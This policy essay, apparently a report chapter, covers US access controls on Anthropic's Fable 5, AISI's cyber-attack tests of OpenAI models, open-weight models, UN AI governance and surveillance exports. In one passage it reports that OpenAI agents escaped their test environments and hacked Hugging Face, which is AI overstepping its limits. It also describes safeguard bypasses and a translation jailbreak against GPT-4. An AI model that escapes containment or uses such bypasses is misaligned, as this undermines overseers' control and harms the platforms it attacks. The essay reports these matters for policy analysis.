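OpenAI was also affected. In late June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), which called the regulatory environment "ad hoc". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds much like the preclearance Trump had disclaimed four weeks earlier. It doesn't contradict the disclaimer, which covers only the voluntary review, because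 the government had used its export-control powers instead. But the disclaimer doesn't limit those powers, so foreign customers can hardly rely on it.

### Was the directive justified?

The best argument for the directive is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. Anyone who found a general way around Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos. The government had learned of one bypass and may not have known its extent. Because the model was hosted, the government could stop access first and investigate afterwards, and the shutdown lasted only 19 days.

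The evidence of danger was weak, though. Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a foreigner barred from Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, and it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's use of Claude. It says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

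Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a clear and transparent process for doing so. It also objected to recalling a model over one narrow bypass, arguing that this standard would stop nearly all new releases if applied generally, because no developer knows how to prevent every bypass.

Some of the confusion arose because the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has started drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

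Nationality was also a poor way to decide who should lose access. If the bypass was dangerous, American criminals could use it too. A defender of the directive could answer that the FBI can arrest a hacker in Ohio but not one in Russia. But the directive treated a hospital engineer in Canada like the hacker in Russia, who is much more likely to have a stolen or resold account.

### What the newest models can do

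The case for some kind of restriction has strengthened since June. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, a task the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with better defences and no deliberately planted way in.

AISI announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy on the institute's first try (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

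| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra got in twelve times in a row, but it might not always succeed, since a model with an 80% success rate would still do that about 7% of the time. The difference would matter little to an attacker, who could try again at $168 an attempt.

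Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off and no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team may be the biggest of these limitations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that the AI attack tools now in use are easy to detect, so the tests left out a defence that currently works well. The missing safeguards matter less for access policy, because anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an equally capable open-weight model could remove the safeguards.

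OpenAI had already concluded from its own tests of Astra that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models.

Models' hacking abilities are improving at a pace that is hard to plan for. In November 2025, AISI estimated that they doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate would mean almost a threefold increase in a year, and the second almost a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

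### What other countries lost

AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and private testers. The directive applied to any foreign national, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. On those terms, British testers could no longer use the model. This was also bad for American security, because outside testers are among the people most likely to find a serious bypass before criminals do.

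Foreign testing continued. AISI had access to an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's public launch. But such access depends on the developer's goodwill and, since June, on the US government not objecting. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power. It made no matching promise to Britain, Kenya or the other members of the institutes' network.

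Most countries never had access to Mythos. The expansion covered "more than fifteen" countries, but even if it had covered thirty, over 160 UN members would have been left out. Fable was a poor substitute for Mythos for security teams in those countries, because its filters block ambiguous requests, including requests to look for vulnerabilities, and pass them to an older model.

Such a team can now apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for which the company mentions no nationality condition. A team admitted this autumn still got access several months later than the first partners.

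### Does early access for some protect everyone?

Supporters of staged release say that those months were not really lost, because Apple and Microsoft need to fix their software only once for the repair to reach everyone who installs the update, in any country. This argument is a good one when the software is used worldwide.

According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone. He credited AI in general, so it is unclear how many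 of these fixes came from Glasswing and how many from people using ordinary public models.

The argument is much weaker for local software. If a contractor wrote a country's tax software for that country alone, no Glasswing partner has a reason to check it. Updates also do not help a clinic that never installs them, and may even leave it worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

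Real attacks suggest that local problems matter most. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, which it attributed largely to the spread of hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (an API lets other software use a model). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Typical examples are a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection, which neither Apple nor Microsoft can fix for someone else.

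This evidence also limits how much the excluded countries can blame on their lack of access. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A ministry with no security staff would have gained little from Mythos, and would probably do better with two trained people and an ordinary model.

A head start also helps little if a rival catches up quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, within weeks of Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available. One company's restraint therefore gave the software industry less time than it may have hoped for, though GPT-5.5's safeguards presumably prevented some misuse.

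Early access for some organisations also protects others, but countries with the most home-made or neglected software benefit least. Admitting more organisations, such as a national cyber agency from every country that has one, would spread the protection more evenly but make a leak more likely. If each organisation had a one in a thousand chance of leaking its access to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% with 150 organisations and 63% with 1,000. If the model is hosted, though, the developer can close a leaking account, so the extra risk seems worth taking for agencies that protect a whole country.

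### Models that nobody can withdraw

None of these controls works once a developer has published a model's weights. Open-weight models therefore appeal to countries worried about being cut off, which can also keep their data at home when they use them. In June 2026, users of Fable lost access to it in one evening. Before then, a sudden cut-off could sound far-fetched.

Open weights also serve people whom no company would supply. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has campaigned for open software since it was founded.

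The argument against open-weight models is that they give criminals the same independence as hospitals, because a developer cannot monitor or ban people who run a model on their own computers. In summer 2026, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the safeguards of recent open-weight models had barely hindered its tests. Those models were also cheap to run. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

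Much of the public argument comes from people with a commercial interest in the outcome. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which makes its money from hosted models, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The Chinese developer Moonshot had commercial reasons to choose open weights. Demand for its Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity within three days of the July launch, and publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own chips (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). If American export controls contributed to that shortage, they gave Moonshot another reason to publish the weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

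How much these limits matter depends on how far open models are behind closed ones, and estimates differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability.

| Source | What it compares | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
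| AISI, summer 2026 | attacks on simulated networks | almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | general ability, on an index by Epoch AI | about 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |

Open models are catching up in hacking. They are now four to seven months behind the most capable models, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar hacking abilities between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that open models may not reproduce this year's big jumps on the same schedule, but organisations that wait to find out will have no time left to prepare.

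The American position is hard to make sense of. In June the government barred all foreigners from using Fable 5 because of a report by Amazon's own researchers. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which matches Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Ergo may well be less dangerous, since general ability is not the same as hacking ability. Still, the government treated foreign use of a monitored model as an emergency, and less than six months later people anywhere could download a model of similar general ability whose use nobody monitors.

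According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. A ban would have stopped Ergo but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model from China. It would have given countries that want a model nobody can take away from them even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

A delay looks more promising than a ban. A developer could offer a new model only as a hosted service for some months, so that security teams everywhere have time to use it, and then publish the weights. Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3, but it planned to publish the weights ten days after the launch, and few hospitals can find and fix many security flaws in that time.

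## Whether safety norms shut out countries that came later

A rule that delayed the publication of a model's weights would make a university in Nairobi wait for a model it could run itself, while the developer's own staff were already using a newer one. Some governments suspect that safety rules in general will work like this. In full, the objection runs:

1. Safety duties such as testing before release have fixed costs, which a developer pays whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.
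2. Fixed costs weigh most on small developers, and most developers in countries that came late to AI are small.
3. The governments and companies that write the rules are already ahead.
4. The rules therefore preserve their lead, whatever their authors intend.

### What ministers said in September 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from that week. The speakers behind five of these statements wanted different things, though the statements are often read as the same complaint.

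| Country and speaker | Statement | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Ishaq Dar | "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" | limits on AI that all countries help to set |
| Nigeria, Kashim Shettima | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" | less alarm and more foreign partners |
| India, S. Jaishankar | each nation has a right to develop its own models | freedom to choose a national strategy |
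| Barbados, Mia Mottley | AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" | rules, with small states among the authors |
| South Africa, Ronald Lamola | "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" | a say, and more processing of African minerals in Africa |

Only Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, made the gatekeeping argument. He told the Security Council that a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back. But he also wanted humans to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). He objected to letting "a handful of companies or capitals" decide.

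Mottley and Lamola were asking for a say in writing the standards, and South Africa had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models three days before Lamola spoke. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made the same demand more sharply. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports her saying that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Only President Javier Milei of Argentina objected to regulation itself, and he promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively.

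Nigeria's statement, published in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. It has little to do with gatekeeping. Nigerian lawmakers have been more cautious. Four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024, and one of them would require risk assessments and impose penalties. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, that bill, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not sort AI systems by level of risk. A start-up in Lagos could therefore face heavier duties at home than it would under the EU's law.

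None of the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote mentions the cost of complying with safety rules, which is where the objection starts.

### Who would pay for the tests

Most rules for frontier models exempt small developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs the full set of tests, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, one of the best-known Chinese models of 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is only a third of the threshold.

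DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. An equally efficient developer would spend about $17 million to reach the EU's threshold, not counting staff and failed experiments. A company that can spend that much on one training run can probably afford to test the model.

The rules are looser still for companies that adapt someone else's model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The cheaper projects that the World Bank recommends to poorer countries, which adapt open models to local languages, would rarely come near that threshold.

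These exemptions may shrink because the EU's threshold is fixed while chips get cheaper every year. Developers who start late will exceed a threshold that only the leading developers could reach when lawmakers set it. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it can also designate a model below it if the model is capable enough. California's 2025 frontier AI law handles this better by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

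The objection is stronger against rules for AI products. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no size threshold, so a Kenyan start-up that sells hiring software in Europe will have to comply once the postponed rules apply. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That is about a fifth to a third of annual revenue for a firm with €1 million in revenue, and at most about 0.03% for one with €1 billion. The EU has since simplified the duties of smaller firms, which should reduce the difference but not remove it.

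Privacy law provides some evidence that such costs favour the leaders. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology vendors they used by about 15%. The vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its smaller rivals. By the end of the year, though, websites were using as many vendors as before, so this case does not show lasting exclusion.

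Voluntary norms can hardly exclude anyone yet. A developer in Accra that ignores the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call loses no customers and pays no fine. That would change if governments made market access conditional on accepting such norms, as President Macron advocated in November for the Paris Call's principles. They would then need something like California's revenue threshold to avoid shutting out small foreign firms.

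### Who writes the rules

The United States and China lead in AI. According to a United Nations transcript, Paula Bogantes Zamora told a UN meeting in July that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

But the countries that lead in AI are no longer the ones writing the rules. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, and neither has a frontier developer. The United States opposes most of the new texts, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If the United States wanted to use international rules to protect its lead, it would presumably not oppose them.

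A stronger argument is that the leading *companies* write rules for themselves. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the established firms will have already defined what counts as reasonable by the time later developers arrive. The United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That is close to what Dar feared, although an agreement between the two countries most able to cause an accident may make everyone else safer.

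Rules can also leave countries out by omitting the risks that concern them. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 lists four groups of risks: harm to the environment, such as electronic waste and data centres that strain the water supply; problems within AI systems, such as bias and poor data protection; wider effects, such as unemployment; and threats to African values and knowledge. None of these is among the main concerns of the Paris Call, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An African government could agree with everything in the Paris Call, sign it, and still find its own priorities missing.

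### Three ways to limit the pace

Dar was talking about the pace of development, not tests. How a limit on pace affects latecomers depends on how governments design it. Suppose the leading country can use 100 units of compute to train a model, and a country that started late can use 10.

- **A ceiling for everyone.** If nobody may exceed 100, the leader stops and the latecomer can catch up.
- **A speed limit for everyone.** If both may grow by 20% a year, after five years the leader has about 249 units and the latecomer about 25. The ratio is still ten to one, and the gap in units has more than doubled.
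- **A ceiling combined with access restrictions.** If the leader stops at 100 and refuses to sell chips to the latecomer, the latecomer stays near 10.

A ceiling would help countries that came later, so Dar's warning applies only to the other two designs. Pakistan has reason to worry about the last of these because its companies already need American licences to import advanced AI chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for excluding latecomers, since it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India called this discriminatory, and neither India nor Pakistan joined. Both later built nuclear weapons, so the cutoff did not stop them. In September, Jaishankar insisted on each nation's right to its own AI models, which fits that history, though he did not mention the treaty.

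A duty to test has no such date. Established developers must also test their new models, and they usually have more of them to test.

### Why poorer countries may need safety norms more

When a developer pays to test a model before release and fix the problems it finds, people benefit in every country where the model is available, including countries with no AI industry. If no one does the tests, those countries have to detect and repair the damage themselves.

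Few poor countries could meet a safety norm that required a team to respond to computer security incidents. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for technology, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is very roughly one team for every 3 million people in high-income countries and one for every 100 million in low-income countries. The count does not measure how good the teams are, but differences in what counts as a team are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

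A small country also cannot easily make up for missing international norms with its own law. If Barbados, with about 280,000 people, demanded a separate safety test, a developer might leave the market, and many would if a hundred small states each demanded a different test. Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the UN session in July, argued that the world has enough AI principles and now needs "a common way to prove they're being implemented". Common tests would cost a small developer less than a hundred national ones, which also answers part of the fixed-cost objection.

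But the protection only works for people whose circumstances the developer has tested. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer, compared with less than 1% for the same requests in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers have worked on the problem since. The finding still matters to rich countries, because an attacker in London can also use a translation program.

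### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a Singapore-led exercise in which the network of AI safety institutes took up this problem. Institutes from nine members, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. A second AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not. People who knew the language then graded the answers so the institutes could check whether the automatic grades were reliable.

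The safeguards tended to be a little weaker outside English and were weakest against jailbreaks. The gap varied with the language and the kind of harm. Human and automatic grades also disagreed often enough that the institutes advised against relying on an AI grader alone. That is a problem for poorer countries, because automatic grading would make it cheap to test a model in dozens of languages.

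Ten languages is a small sample of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. Kiswahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa, and it has far more written material than most neighbouring languages. If the institutes spread the prompts evenly, each language had about 120 per category, so a difference of a few percentage points in one category could be due to chance. Neither model was at the frontier. A translated prompt can also miss dangers specific to a place, such as an insult that incites violence in only one country.

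Even so, the exercise is good evidence against the claim that safety work serves only the leading countries. Kenya took part as a tester, and judging the Kiswahili answers properly required people who speak the language.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies in 2025 to spread influence over AI rules more widely. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence but does not write rules. Its 40 members come from every region, serve in a personal capacity, and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. In a preliminary report a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

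The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is for governments, and any of them can attend. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia and drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General Guterres later said that 111 of those countries, about two-thirds, had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

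The session produced a summary by its two chairs, not a negotiated agreement, and no government took on a duty by attending. The summary lists four "emerging areas of convergence", which are closing the gaps in access, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating more. It also says that developing countries should gain the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, as well as access to it. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

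The consultations before the session cast doubt on the idea that safety is a rich country's concern. More than half of the 1,500-plus written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. ITU does not break down the rankings by region, but many people in developing countries probably ranked safety above capacity-building while their governments did the reverse.

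Two Indian researchers make a related criticism. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, accuse both the Dialogue and the panel of assuming that more access to AI is good in itself, without asking who profits or whether the technology works. They also complain that:

- neither body clearly names the companies and governments responsible for the harms it describes;
- participants hardly discussed AI in war or in domestic surveillance;
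- the UN has no power to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments;
- the United States stayed outside the Dialogue or on its margins.

Enforcement is probably lacking because many of the 163 delegations would have stayed away from a body that could bind them. The panel has less excuse for not saying who is responsible, because its members are independent and can name a company without anyone's permission. It has since become more specific. In September it described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

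### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, and the heads of several AI safety institutes. They kept military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

Mottley, the host, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a state that cannot understand and oversee AI systems cannot protect its people. She also wanted frontier developers to pay if one of their agents hacks a Barbadian bank, and governments to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a model in an emergency. A buyer's right to stop using a product is reasonable, but it would do little to protect the bank, because an agent attacking from servers in Virginia would continue after Barbados cut off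 its own access.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The most concrete proposal about access came from participants, who suggested giving countries a basic level of compute through regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide these pools.

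A useful pool of chips need not be very expensive. An Nvidia H100 costs about $25,000, so 400 would cost about $10 million, plus the servers, the building and the electricity. The 15 members of the Caribbean Community could then run about three eight-chip servers each, which is enough to adapt small models or test many open-weight ones. The pool would not help them test a hosted model such as Claude, which takes hardly any chips but requires the developer's permission. Pools in some regions would also depend on the American government, since a data centre in Egypt, for instance, needs an American licence to import the chips.

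The main safety proposal came from Guterres, who wants governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Gill had explained beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

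The summit did join the two aims in one area, evaluation in local languages. The UN panel's brief on capacity-building, published the day before, finds that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages. A Barbadian team that tests a health chatbot in Bajan, the local creole, learns whether it gives dangerous advice and whether patients can use it, and gains skills for testing the next model.

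The compute pools and the risk framework are not yet connected. Participants described the pools as a way to give countries basic computing power, without reserving any of it for safety tests. The framework promises support but has no budget for it, and Guterres has proposed a separate Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for such support. Donors could therefore pay for chips without funding testers, or governments could agree on tests that poor countries are unable to run.

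Connecting the fund and the framework would not take much. The fund could pay for a testing team at each pool, and the framework could require developers to publish their safety results separately for each major language. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to make these changes, with about eleven months left of the year Guterres gave them.

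## When access to AI helps governments repress

A regional pool of chips or a fund for AI skills would reach most people through their governments, and some of those governments jail their critics. Fairness between states can therefore conflict with individual rights, most sharply over surveillance. If police in a poor country have far less AI than London's, fairness between states might favor giving them more, but the people they watch may not want them to have it.

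### Whose access?

"Equitable access" can mean access for countries or for people. Suppose a city of two million in a poor country wants to buy 5,000 street cameras with facial recognition to look for missing children and wanted robbers.

If the right to AI access belongs to countries, the purchase is progress because the city gets a tool that richer cities already have. A foreign government that blocked the sale would widen the gap. China's claim that all *countries* have an equal right to develop and use AI supports this view.

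If access belongs to people, the number of cameras matters less than how they affect a resident. She cannot use them herself, but she benefits if they help the police find her child and is harmed if they identify her at a protest. This answer does not rule out the sale, because a camera network that passed the three-part test for limiting rights could leave her better off.

The second answer is more convincing, since the reason to share AI between countries is presumably to help the people who live in them. But a practical argument for the first is that most people get their schools and clinics from the state, so a foreigner who refuses to deal with it may have no way to reach them.

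The city's example is hard because the good and bad uses run on the same equipment. The police can switch from searching for robbers to searching for protesters just by loading different photographs, even years after the supplier has checked the contract. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises reporting by Stephen Kafeero that Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests. The government was also exploring links between the system and its tax and immigration agencies.

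### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,636 deals in this trade between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The four economists searched the sources of a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, along with the websites and press coverage of the companies it named and of 2,878 surveillance firms in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them.

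The economists then divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and everyone else, using a standard score of political institutions.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more in total, as expected, since they are richer. To allow for this, the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomics. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this pattern. But China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals in the right-hand column, and the United States for a tenth, so most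 of those deals came from other countries.

The study's most suggestive finding is that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the likelihood rose by about 7 percentage points. The standard error is about 4 points, so the true effect could be small, but the estimate rises to 9 or 10 points with controls for trends and trade. The economists found no similar pattern for American surveillance AI, for other Chinese technologies, or in mature democracies.

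Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. Beraja and colleagues think a government that is tightening its control may import the AI and weaken elections at the same time, and they don't claim that the imports caused the decline. They found a similar though less certain decline where the AI came from the United States. One of the 21 countries that imported the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

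The evidence of a causal effect is better inside China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier study by the same economists, found that facial recognition helped local authorities suppress unrest. Together, the two studies suggest that refusing to sell cameras would not have saved many democracies but could have protected some protesters.

### Language models that read for the censor

The trade data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Governments have since acquired a more flexible tool, the language model, which can classify posts by meaning and so catch satire and euphemism that keyword filters miss.

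In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the dataset. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media for protests. The users claimed to be sending reports to Chinese security services, and the tool appeared to run at least partly on Meta's open-weight Llama. That October, OpenAI described another banned user who had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs and others the police considered high-risk.

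These cases are better evidence of intentions than of results, because OpenAI could not see whether anyone deployed the tools. Cost is unlikely to have prevented deployment. At $0.07 per million tokens, the price of a basic model in late 2024, processing 10 million 100-token posts a day would cost about $70 daily.

Companies in democracies also supply older kinds of monitoring equipment. Pakistan's national firewall, which can block websites and the private connections people use to get around blocking, first ran on technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Sandvine pulled out in 2023 and China's Geedge Networks replaced it, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). The new version still used components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France. A separate phone-tapping system, built mostly with German and Emirati technology, can spy on more than four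 million people at a time. Niagara told Reuters that it follows American export rules (The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*), which would mean that those rules did not prevent the sale.

### What export rules refuse

Chip controls mostly aim to keep AI from hostile states. A smaller set of export rules is meant to protect people from their own governments.

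The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers *cyber-surveillance items*, products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. Companies need a licence to export the items on the EU's control list. They also need one for an unlisted item if the authorities tell them that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. National officials decide whether to grant each licence, and they have to consider the risk of repression but don't have to refuse every export that carries it.

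EU governments seldom refuse to license exports of surveillance technology. In 2024, they approved 293 exports of cyber-surveillance items and denied 13, or about 4% of decisions, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2023, they approved 330 and denied 20. The low refusal rate could mean that companies don't apply when they expect to be denied. But Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026) found that in 2022 Bulgaria had licensed phone-interception systems, software for breaking into devices, or both, for Azerbaijan. At least six EU countries had sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with records of abuse (The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026)).

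Human Rights Watch had to send freedom-of-information requests to every member state to learn this much. The Commission has governments report the types of technology and the destinations separately, so its figures don't show which technology went to which country. The Commission told the group that combined data might breach commercial confidentiality, because so few companies export such items (Quartz (2026)). It began reviewing the whole regulation in June 2026.

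These rules might not cover the city's cameras at all. About 93% of the applications in 2024 were for phone interception, communications monitoring or intrusion software. The Commission's 2024 guidelines do not treat facial recognition as automatically covered, because it has many other uses. A supplier could also argue that cameras in plain sight are not covert.

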